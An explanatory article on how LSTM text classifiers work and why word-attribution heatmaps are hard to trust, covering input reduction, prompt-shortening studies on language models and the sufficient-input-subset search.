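# Recurrent text classifiers that decide on a few words, and why feature attributions fail to explain them

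## How recurrent networks classify text and how attributions score words

A recurrent neural network classifies a text by reading it one word at a time and updating a running summary, the hidden state, after each word. A final layer then turns the summary into a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The best-known recurrent network, the long short-term memory (LSTM), was a standard tool for classifying texts and answering questions about them in the second half of the 2010s. Transformers have since taken over most of that work. People can't tell why an LSTM chose a label by reading its weights, so researchers devised feature attribution methods, which score each input word by its contribution to one prediction. A text coloured by these scores is called a heatmap.

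*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that makes both the network and the heatmap hard to trust. Feng and colleagues gave DrQA, a question-answering system built on LSTMs, a short passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the passage, John Jacob Astor IV put up $100,000 for a new lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. DrQA correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues then deleted the question words that an attribution method scored as least important, until only "did" remained. DrQA gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91. The passage still contained the answer, but no human could tell from "did" what the question was.

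### From words to a hidden state

A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a list of numbers, the word's embedding. Researchers usually start from ready-made embeddings such as word2vec or GloVe, which are learned from large collections of text so that words appearing in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The film-review network that Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) trained for *Beyond Word Importance* is fairly typical, with 300 numbers for each word and 168 for the hidden state.

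Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the $t$-th word and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that word. The simplest recurrent network computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

where training sets the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vector $b$, which are the same at every position, and $\tanh$ squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. This network overwrites its whole state at every word. The LSTM adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, which serves as a memory, and three gates that control it:

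$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material enters the memory, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. The new material comes from the current word and the previous hidden state:

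$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

With $\odot$ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, the LSTM then updates its memory,

$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

and computes the hidden state from it:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The memory and the hidden state both start at zero.

Substituting the equation for $c_t$ into itself, step after step, gives the final memory as a sum with one term per word:

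$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

Each word's term shrinks with every forget gate that comes after it. A gate that stays at 0.9 for twenty words leaves about 12% of the original. Because the sum has one term per word, it can be read as an attribution, and *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) builds a method on a decomposition of this sort. But the term for word $t$ also depends on the other words. Its $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on $h_{t-1}$, and so on all the earlier words, while the forget gates depend on the later ones. The word "favorite" can enter the memory quite differently after "used to be my" than after "this is my". This mixing is the reason for using an LSTM, but it also makes it hard to divide the credit among single words.

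Many classifiers are bidirectional. They run two separate LSTMs, one from the first word to the last and one from the last to the first, and join the two final hidden states into one longer vector. DrQA needs to point at a place in a passage, so it keeps the joined states at every word of the passage, and two classifiers then pick the word where the answer begins and the word where it ends. (Feng and colleagues print only one confidence for the Tesla question, although the system produces one for each end.)

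### From scores to a confidence

For a classifier with $C$ labels the last layer computes one score per label, $z = W h_T$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(z_k)}$$

The network predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If a review scores 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative", the network predicts "positive" with confidence 0.88.

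The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. They sum to one for any input, even a scrambled or nearly empty text. An ordinary softmax classifier has no output for "none of these", and the closest it can come is to give every label the same probability, which is one third when there are three labels. Confidence also changes very little when one label is already far ahead. Removing a word worth two points might cut a lead from 6 to 4, which lowers the confidence only from 0.998 to 0.982, whereas losing the same two points from a lead of 1 would flip the label. This matters for any attribution method that measures importance by changes in confidence.

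### The tasks

Experiments on these networks commonly use three kinds of task. In textual entailment, the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how the hypothesis relates to the premise. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the usual dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has over 500,000 sentence pairs. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) prints three of these pairs with the same premise, in which a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down aeroplane. The hypothesis that the person is outdoors on a horse follows from the premise (entailment), the hypothesis that the person is ordering an omelette at a diner conflicts with it (contradiction), and the hypothesis that the person is training the horse for a competition may or may not be true (neutral).

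The Tesla question comes from SQuAD, a reading comprehension test by Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016). Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions for it about passages from Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage.

Sentiment analysis is the simplest of the three because the network reads one text and predicts one label. The film reviews mostly come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where they are 2 to 52 words long. Each review has one label, from a set of either two or five, with the five ranging from very negative to very positive. Researchers have also used beer reviews, where the network predicts the reviewer's rating of one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma.

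### Scoring words by removal

Suppose a sentiment network reads "not worth the time" and predicts "negative" with confidence 0.95. The most direct way to find out which word matters is to take each one away in turn and run the network again. This is leave-one-out. With $f(y \mid x)$ for the confidence in the predicted label $y$, and $x_{-i}$ for the text without its $i$-th word, the score is

$$s_i = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

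With invented figures, the calculation might go like this:

| Text | Confidence in "negative" | Word removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not worth the time | 0.95 | none | |
| worth the time | 0.10 | not | 0.85 |
| not the time | 0.80 | worth | 0.15 |
| not worth time | 0.94 | the | 0.01 |
| not worth the | 0.97 | time | −0.02 |

A negative score means that the network's confidence was higher without the word. For a text of $n$ words, the method requires $n$ runs of the network in addition to the original one.

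Feng and colleagues trace leave-one-out to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which scores words somewhat differently, by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the *correct* label. In a review that called a film flat but praised one performance, "revelatory" scored −0.90 because a network trained on film reviews was much better at recognising the review as negative without that word. Scoring against the correct label is useful for finding errors, but explaining what a network did, right or wrong, requires scoring against the label it predicted.

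Occlusion keeps the word's place in the sequence and sets its embedding to zero:

$$s_t = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{|x_t=0})$$

Here $f_c$ can be either the raw score of label $c$ or its probability, and the two can rank words differently because softmax flattens as the probability nears 1. Occlusion differs from deletion because an LSTM does not skip a zero vector. It still performs a step, with gates that depend on $h_{t-1}$ and the bias terms, so it loses a little of its memory and may add a little to it. Setting the vector for the first word of "not worth the time" to zero makes the memory after that step $\sigma(b_i) \odot \tanh(b_g)$, which is generally not zero. The names also vary between papers. Murdoch and colleagues call setting the vector to zero "leave one out" and attribute the procedure to Li and colleagues.

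For a text of $T$ words, occlusion takes $T$ further runs of $T$ steps each, so the computation grows with the square of the length, as Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*. This is tolerable for a twenty-word film review but slow for long documents.

### Scoring words by gradients

Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of $f_c$ with respect to a word's embedding lists how fast the output would change if one nudged each number in the embedding, and one forward and one backward run of the network deliver the gradients for all the words together. Arras and colleagues define two scores from it:

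$$\text{gradient: } \; s_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \rVert_2^2 \qquad\quad \text{gradient × input: } \; s_t = \nabla_{x_t} f_c(x) \cdot x_t$$

An example with two-number embeddings, again using invented values, shows the difference. "Not" has the embedding (1, 2) and, for the label "negative", the gradient (0.1, 0.3). "Worth" has the embedding (2, −1) and, for the same label, the gradient (−0.3, 0.1). The plain gradient score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 for both. Gradient × input gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for "not" and −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7 for "worth". The first score measures only how sensitive the output is to a word, while the second also has a sign, which here marks "not" as evidence for the label and "worth" as evidence against it.

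Gradient × input is in effect a quick estimate of occlusion. If the network's output changed linearly between the real embedding and zero, the dot product would equal the drop in output exactly. Feng and colleagues used it in place of leave-one-out in all their experiments and report that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search.

The network is not linear, however. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple counterexample, a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, even though the output depends only on $x$.

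### Four more elaborate methods

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, this gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient computations enough in most cases, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. They recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text, while Murdoch and colleagues settled on a row of full stops after much trial and error. A set of axioms singles out the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the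 path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. LIME generates many copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of word presences to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the word scores. The amount of computation depends on the number of copies (5,000 in one of the paper's examples), and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no sum faithful to the classifier if it is strongly non-linear even close to the input. The meaning of "missing" also varies in LIME, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of its many variants, describes masking or replacing the word.

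Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score of the chosen label backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to it. The multiplications of signals by gates in an LSTM need a special rule. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. The procedure requires one forward and one backward pass.

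Contextual decomposition, the method of Murdoch and colleagues, scores whole phrases as well as words. It splits every hidden state into two parts, $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ involves anything else. It carries this split through the LSTM equations to the final step and takes $W\beta_T$ as the phrase's score. It can therefore score "my favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative within one negative phrase. Scoring every word takes about as many runs as occlusion does.

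### Faithful and plausible explanations

All these methods return a number for every word, even if the number is meaningless. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model is correct.

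An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how a faithful explanation can look absurd. They trained a support vector machine, which is not a recurrent network, to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME had therefore explained the classifier correctly, although anyone judging by eye would blame LIME for the odd weights.

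Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps help users without being faithful. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking heatmaps would accompany correct answers, but no heatmap would describe what the model did. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human ratings, because people who could tell a faithful heatmap from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the heatmap. They also expect no method to be faithful on every input, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

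Attributions are hard to test without human judges. The obvious test is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. They report that they could not think of an experiment that separated the effects of altering the data from those of a faulty model or attribution method. Du and colleagues raise much the same problem for recurrent networks.

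A heatmap of the Tesla question with "did" in the brightest colour would look wrong but might be accurate, because DrQA gives the same answer when the question is reduced to "did". The heatmap can't establish whether DrQA also relies on "did" when the other words are present.

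## Finding the decisive words by input reduction

Feng and colleagues reduced the Tesla question to "did" using input reduction, a procedure they presented in 2018 at a conference on natural language processing in Brussels. A heatmap highlights the highest-scoring words, whereas input reduction deletes the lowest-scoring words one at a time, checking after each deletion whether the network still gives the same answer. If the scores measure importance, the remaining words should be the important ones, and a reader should be able to see from them roughly why the network answered as it did.

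### The algorithm

The procedure needs a trained network, one input and a way to score words. The correct label plays no part in it.

1. Run the network on the full text $x$ and record the label $y$ that it predicts.
2. Score each word by leave-one-out, the fall in the confidence in $y$ when that word alone is deleted.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the network on the shorter text. If it still predicts $y$, return to step 2 with the shorter text. If it predicts anything else, put the word back and stop.

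The lowest score is the most negative one, not the one closest to zero. In the invented example "not worth the time", "time" scored −0.02 and "the" scored 0.01, so "time" would be deleted first. Because each step makes the deletion that lowers confidence least or raises it most, high confidence at the end is partly a product of the search.

Cutting a twelve-word question down to one word would take 77 runs of the network with exact leave-one-out scores, but it takes eleven forward and eleven backward runs with the gradient × input scores that Feng and colleagues used. They recompute the scores in each round because deleting a single word can change the whole heatmap.

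This simple version can stop too early. Suppose five words remain and deleting the lowest-scoring one flips the label. Deleting the second-lowest might not have flipped it, but the procedure never tries. To find shorter texts, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which follows several partly reduced texts in parallel and considers the $k$ lowest-scoring words for deletion instead of only one. They set

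$$k = \max(1, \min(5, L - 3))$$

where $L$ is the current number of words. With eight or more words left, the search considers five deletions. With seven words it considers four, with six it considers three, with five it considers two, and from four words down it again considers only the lowest-scoring word. Feng and colleagues chose a maximum of five because larger beams gave comparable results. One text often yields several reduced inputs of the same length. There is no guarantee that any of them is the shortest possible, since the search never looks at most combinations of words.

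The version of the algorithm matters when repeating the experiment. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on language-processing models, includes a recipe for input reduction that, unlike the original algorithm, forbids deleting stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "on". With this rule, the Tesla question could never shrink to "did", because "what" and "on" would have to stay too.

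### A reduction step by step

Feng and colleagues print one complete reduction path, for a passage about the two teams in a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practised, and DrQA correctly answers "Stanford University" at every step. The table below gives its confidences for the first and last words of the answer, and their product, which DrQA uses to choose between possible answers.

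| Question | First word | Last word | Product | Deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
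| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

The first word deleted is "Broncos". Without it, the question could be about either team, and the passage gives a different answer for each, so a person would have to guess. Yet DrQA's confidence hardly changes, and by the gradient score "Broncos" was the least important word in the question.

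Feng and colleagues trace the low score for the team's name to the network rather than the attribution method, and they are right. The score is meant to measure how much the network's confidence depends on the word. The confidence does not depend on it, so the low score is accurate, even though the network's behaviour is strange.

Deleting "Broncos" shows that DrQA can reach "Stanford University" without that word, but not that it doesn't use team names. It might still switch to San Jose State if the question named the Panthers, and fall back on "Stanford University" when the question names no team. Testing this would require replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", which input reduction can't do because it only deletes words.

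The caption to this example describes the confidence as high throughout. That is true of the first six lines, but deleting "Where" lowers the product from 0.84 to 0.20. The fall makes sense, since "where" marks the answer as a place. The procedure still deleted the word because the answer stayed the same, and it sets no limit on how far the confidence may fall.

### How short the inputs become

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the validation sets of three tasks. For SQuAD they used DrQA. For SNLI they used BiMPM, which runs a bidirectional LSTM over the premise and the hypothesis, compares the two sentences in several ways, and feeds the comparisons through a second bidirectional LSTM to predict a label. The third task was visual question answering (VQA), where the model answers a question about a photograph using an LSTM for the question and a separate network for the image.

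In each task they shortened only the question or the hypothesis, and left the SQuAD passage, the SNLI premise and the photograph whole. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, explain why this makes sense for reading comprehension. The answer is a stretch of the passage, so deleting words from the passage changes which answers are available, and deleting everything except the answer would leave the system nothing else to choose.

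The reduced inputs were very short:

| Task | Text shortened | Accuracy on full inputs | Mean words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | question | 77.41 | 2.27 |
| SNLI | hypothesis | 85.71 | 1.50 |
| VQA | question | 61.61 | 2.30 |

Accuracy is the same on the reduced inputs as on the full ones because the procedure never changes the prediction. Longpre and colleagues report that the average SQuAD question has 11.54 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so reduction removes about four-fifths of a typical question.

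Input reduction often leaves only a string of function words. In one passage, the Broncos beat the Pittsburgh Steelers in one round of the playoffs and the New England Patriots in the next, the AFC Championship game. The question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" shrank to "Who the defeat the", and DrQA still picked the right opponent. "What is the United States at risk for because of the recession of 2008?" became "is the risk the".

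Input reduction guarantees only that the label stays the same, but the networks mostly stay confident too. Feng and colleagues found that confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Individual examples can differ a good deal from this. One SNLI premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". BiMPM labelled the pair a contradiction with confidence 0.977. When only "dancing" was left of the hypothesis, it kept that label, but its confidence fell to 0.706, still about twice what an even split between three labels would give. The label no longer makes sense, because the premise describes people dancing.

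### What people make of the reduced inputs

A short input is a problem only if it has lost the information that justified the answer. Feng and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers. For each task, they sampled 200 examples that the network had classified correctly. One group of workers answered the full inputs and another answered the reduced ones. In a second test, workers saw the full input and two shortened versions, one from input reduction and one cut to the same length by deleting random words, and chose the version they preferred.

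| Task | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, reduced input | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 fell by about three-fifths on the reduced questions, while the network's did not fall at all. On entailment, the workers scored below the one third expected from random guessing among three labels.

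The results for the other two SNLI labels are less clear. Accuracy on neutral pairs hardly fell, but the workers were poor at those to begin with, and people may tend to answer "neutral" when a hypothesis has only one or two words. On contradictions they still got 60.60% right, which is not very surprising. In an invented example where the premise has two people dancing and the reduced hypothesis is "sleeping", most people would call it a contradiction, and it would be reasonable for a network to do the same. Averaged over the three labels, the workers' accuracy fell from about 69% to 47%, a large loss but still well above chance. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, which is fair for much of SQuAD and for SNLI entailment but too strong for contradictions.

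They also describe the workers' preferences as almost fifty-fifty, which is true of three of the five figures. On VQA, however, workers chose the input-reduction version 61.60% of the time, and on entailment they leaned towards the random one. With 200 independent judgements, a figure produced by chance would usually fall within about seven points of 50%, so the VQA preference is probably real. The reduced VQA questions seem to have made a little more sense to people than random fragments did.

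In all three tasks, the model reads the shortened text alongside a second input left whole, whereas a film review classifier reads only the review. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and for Quizbowl, a trivia game, but give no figures for either. They chose paired tasks for the demonstration because nobody could answer a one-word question about a passage. But if a review shrinks to "terrible", the remaining word is still a good reason to predict "negative". The finding that few words suffice therefore means less for sentiment, and readers need to see the surviving words to judge whether a reduction is sensible.

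### The same words work on other networks

Feng and colleagues took fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three labels, all produced with BiMPM, and gave them to a second network, the Decomposable Attention Model, which compares the words of the two sentences directly and has no recurrent layer. It predicted the same label 81.3% of the time, or for about 122 of the 150. The effect of the reduced inputs is therefore not peculiar to BiMPM, and probably not to recurrent networks either. However, two networks trained for the same task could agree fairly often on any fragment, so the figure would be more informative alongside the agreement rate for randomly shortened hypotheses.

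Longpre and colleagues made such a comparison for reading comprehension, repeating input reduction with DrQA and with two transformers, BERT and XLNet, that had been pretrained on large amounts of general text. Pretraining made little difference to the length of the reduced SQuAD questions, which averaged 2.04 tokens for DrQA, 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. On five other question-answering datasets, the averages for the two transformers were between 1.05 and 2.55 tokens. BERT was more confident on the reduced SQuAD question than on the original in 85% of cases.

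The most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty one. In 40% of cases, the procedure deleted every word and the system still picked the same answer from the passage. Many SQuAD passages evidently have one stretch of text that looks like an answer whatever the question is. In the Tesla example, then, the remaining word "did" may have contributed little, and the answer may have depended almost entirely on the passage.

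Where words did survive, different networks tended to keep the same ones. Longpre and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of words as the share of their combined words that appear in both. Questions reduced with DrQA overlapped by 32.1% with those reduced with BERT, and by 13.0% with randomly shortened questions. Questions reduced with two copies of a network that differed only in the random seed used in training overlapped by 57.1%.

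Even when the surviving words look like noise, they carry information about the answer that networks trained on other data can use. Longpre and colleagues used a BERT model trained on one dataset to reduce questions, then gave the reduced questions to BERT models trained on other datasets. Those models did clearly better on the reduced questions than on randomly shortened ones, closing on average 46.6% of the gap to their performance on the full questions.

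Longpre and colleagues also tested people, on 100 examples of each kind from SQuAD. Their graders scored 91.2 F1 on full questions, 41.6 on questions reduced with BERT, 37.6 on those reduced with XLNet and 26.5 on randomly shortened ones. They conclude that the transformers' reduced questions are no easier for people than DrQA's. However, they mistakenly list as exact match the 31.7 that Feng and colleagues reported as F1 for DrQA. As an F1 score, it is six to ten points below the transformers' scores. But Longpre's graders also scored about ten points higher than Feng's on the full questions, so the difference may come from the graders. The conclusion probably still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems.

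### The same kind of test on language models

A large language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so there is no label to hold constant. Anyone who shortens a prompt must first decide what counts as the same output. The studies that have done this since 2024 used quite different definitions, and readers need to know those definitions to compare the percentages.

The strictest definition requires the model to write exactly the same words. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, gave language models fragments of Wikipedia sentences and recorded how each model continued them when it always took the most probable next token (a word or a piece of one). They then tried deleting each token of the prompt in turn, kept a deletion if the continuation stayed identical, and repeated this until deleting any remaining token would change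 the continuation. This is very close to input reduction, except that it accepts any deletion that preserves the continuation, without using an importance score. With Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they removed 23.8 of 39.0 tokens on average, or 61%. For five other models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the figure was between 54% and 63%.

Those are large cuts, but the continuations were short, averaging 8.4 tokens for Pythia-6.9B. Rakotonirina and colleagues also kept only prompts for which they had found a nonsensical machine-made prompt with the same continuation, and such prompts may be easier than most to shorten.

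The reduced prompts ranged from slightly shortened sentences to what the paper calls "seemingly unstructured token lists". In one prompt about an appeal to the government for additional funding, deleting "the Government for" left "appealed to additional funding, a third", and the model still continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". The last token was by far the hardest to delete, presumably because the continuation has to follow on from it. DrQA, by contrast, answers a question without continuing its wording.

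Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, let the wording vary but hold the logical content fixed. Their models turn each request for a small Python program into a list of requirements joined by a logical formula. The experiment shortens a 1,749-character worked example of this task in the prompt. It uses delta debugging, which programmers developed to shrink inputs that crash a program. Delta debugging tries removing large chunks first, then smaller ones when no large chunk can be removed. A cut is kept only if the model produces the same formulas on two test inquiries as it did with the full example, and does so again when rerun.

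Alfageeh and colleagues removed an average of 65.3% of the characters across six models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, each tested at two settings for output randomness. The average for each model ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. They removed the most with the two largest models, but size does not fully explain the differences, since they removed far more with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model than with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral.

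Labels such as "P1" and "C1", the list of requirements and the formulas tended to survive, while explanations of how one request related to the next were mostly cut, so little of the remaining text was prose. A person who knew the format could probably recognise it as a template. Alfageeh and colleagues call some of the shortened prompts "highly legible", but their evidence is that other *models* could use them. With the randomness set to zero, 22 of 30 transfers from one model to another produced output in the right form, and those 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy. The prompt that Qwen-2.5-32b had shortened worked on none of the other five models. All of these results come from one worked example and two test inquiries, so the percentages are weak evidence about prompts in general.

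A looser definition requires only that the output keep a similar meaning. In *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a long prompt as briefly as it can instead of deleting words from it. The 60 prompts were machine-written and averaged 128 words. Depending on the model and the method, the rewritten prompts were 4% to 25% as long as the originals, and their outputs scored 0.88 to 0.90 against the original outputs on BERTScore, which compares two texts by the embeddings of their words.

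At 4% of its original length, a 128-word prompt has about five words. Five words probably can't preserve the details of a long question about, say, someone's finances. Yet the scores stay within 0.02 of each other whether the prompt keeps 4% or 25% of its length, which suggests that BERTScore doesn't detect much of what was lost. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss nuances. Their short prompts are readable because a language model wrote them as ordinary language, so they are not evidence about whether models respond to fragments that people find meaningless.

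In other work, the shortened input only has to preserve the model's task performance. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses attribution scores to choose which tokens to keep, and found that cutting prompts by 20% preserved the performance of most models on four language tasks. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), pruning sometimes improved performance. One of its pruned prompts, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", is ungrammatical but understandable, unlike "Who the defeat the".

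Missing words can still make language models less accurate. The large cuts come from searches that test each deletion and undo the harmful ones. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) deleted words by part of speech without this check. The mildest version removed articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few other small words from benchmark questions, and stricter versions kept only nouns, verbs and numbers, or only nouns and numbers. The paper tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell even with the mildest version, and with the stricter ones it dropped to single digits in the worst cases. The shorter questions did not save money either. GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per question but wrote 18 more in reply, and because output tokens are more expensive, the cost rose by 15.4%.

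A preposition that can be dropped from one prompt may be essential in another. The same caution applies to recurrent networks. DrQA can answer from "did", so some very short version of the question preserves its answer, but the poor results with randomly shortened questions show that most versions of that length do not.

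## Finding the decisive words by masking

Input reduction keeps the label fixed but sets no minimum confidence, which is why DrQA's confidence in its answer about the Broncos ended at 0.20. It also doesn't test whether the deleted words would have been enough for the same prediction without the remaining ones. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) designed a search that addresses both problems. They mask words instead of deleting them and look for separate groups of words, called sufficient input subsets, that each bring the network's output to a set threshold on their own.

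### Three criteria and three routines

Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for a text $x$, such as the probability of one label or a predicted rating, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. For a set $S$ of word positions, $x_S$ is the text with the words in $S$ left alone and a mask in place of every other word. Carter and colleagues want a collection of sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$, with no word in more than one of them, that meets three criteria:

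1. Each set suffices: $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$.
2. No set contains a smaller one that suffices: there is no $S' \subset S_k$ with $f(x_{S'}) \geq \tau$.
3. The words $R$ outside all the sets do not suffice: $f(x_R) < \tau$.

Trying every set of words is impractical, since a text of only twenty words has over a million of them. There is probably no efficient way to find the smallest set either. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that finding the smallest set that preserves the label under a fixed mask is NP-complete for a common type of non-recurrent network. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Carter and colleagues therefore settle for a greedy search made of three routines.

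Backward selection starts with every word visible. It tries masking each visible word in turn, keeps the mask that leaves the output highest, and repeats this until no word is visible. A second routine then starts from the fully masked text and restores words in reverse order of masking until the output reaches $\tau$. The restored words form one sufficient input subset. An outer routine masks that subset permanently and repeats the whole search on the remaining words as long as the output on those words still reaches $\tau$.

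### A six-word review

Suppose a network predicts how a reviewer rated a beer's aroma, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.85. The review is "not bad at all amazing aroma". With invented scores, backward selection might go like this, with a dash for each masked word:

| Word masked | Text | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| none | not bad at all amazing aroma | 0.92 |
| at | not bad – all amazing aroma | 0.92 |
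| all | not bad – – amazing aroma | 0.91 |
| not | – bad – – amazing aroma | 0.80 |
| bad | – – – – amazing aroma | 0.90 |
| aroma | – – – – amazing – | 0.75 |
| amazing | – – – – – – | 0.55 |

Each row shows the best available option. When four words were left, masking "not" gave 0.80, masking "aroma" 0.75, masking "amazing" 0.60 and masking "bad" 0.55, so the search masked "not".

The second routine starts with the fully masked text, which scores 0.55. Restoring "amazing" raises the score to 0.75, and then restoring "aroma" raises it to 0.90, which passes the threshold, so the subset is "amazing aroma". The outer routine masks those two words and runs the network on "not bad at all". If that scores 0.70, the search ends with one subset in the collection. A score of 0.86 would restart the search on those four words.

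When the search masked "not", "bad" lost its negation and the rating fell below 0.85. The rating recovered when the search masked "bad" as well. A search that stopped at the first fall would have returned "not bad amazing aroma", twice as many words as necessary. Backward selection therefore always runs until no word is left. Carter and colleagues show the same kind of dip in a network that recognises handwritten digits, where stopping early would have returned too many pixels. Input reduction stops when the label changes, so a dip like this can end it too early, although beam search lets it try some alternatives.

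Six words took 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 runs of the network. A review of 150 words takes 11,325 runs for one pass. Finding $k$ subsets in a text of $p$ words takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The runs within one step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them as a batch, which leaves on the order of $pk$ batches.

### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove two propositions about these subsets. The first is that masking any one more word in a subset takes the classifier's output below the threshold. In the example, "amazing" alone gives 0.75, and "aroma" alone can't give more, because backward selection always keeps the option with the highest output. In any text, if the best option with one word fewer falls below the threshold, all the others do too.

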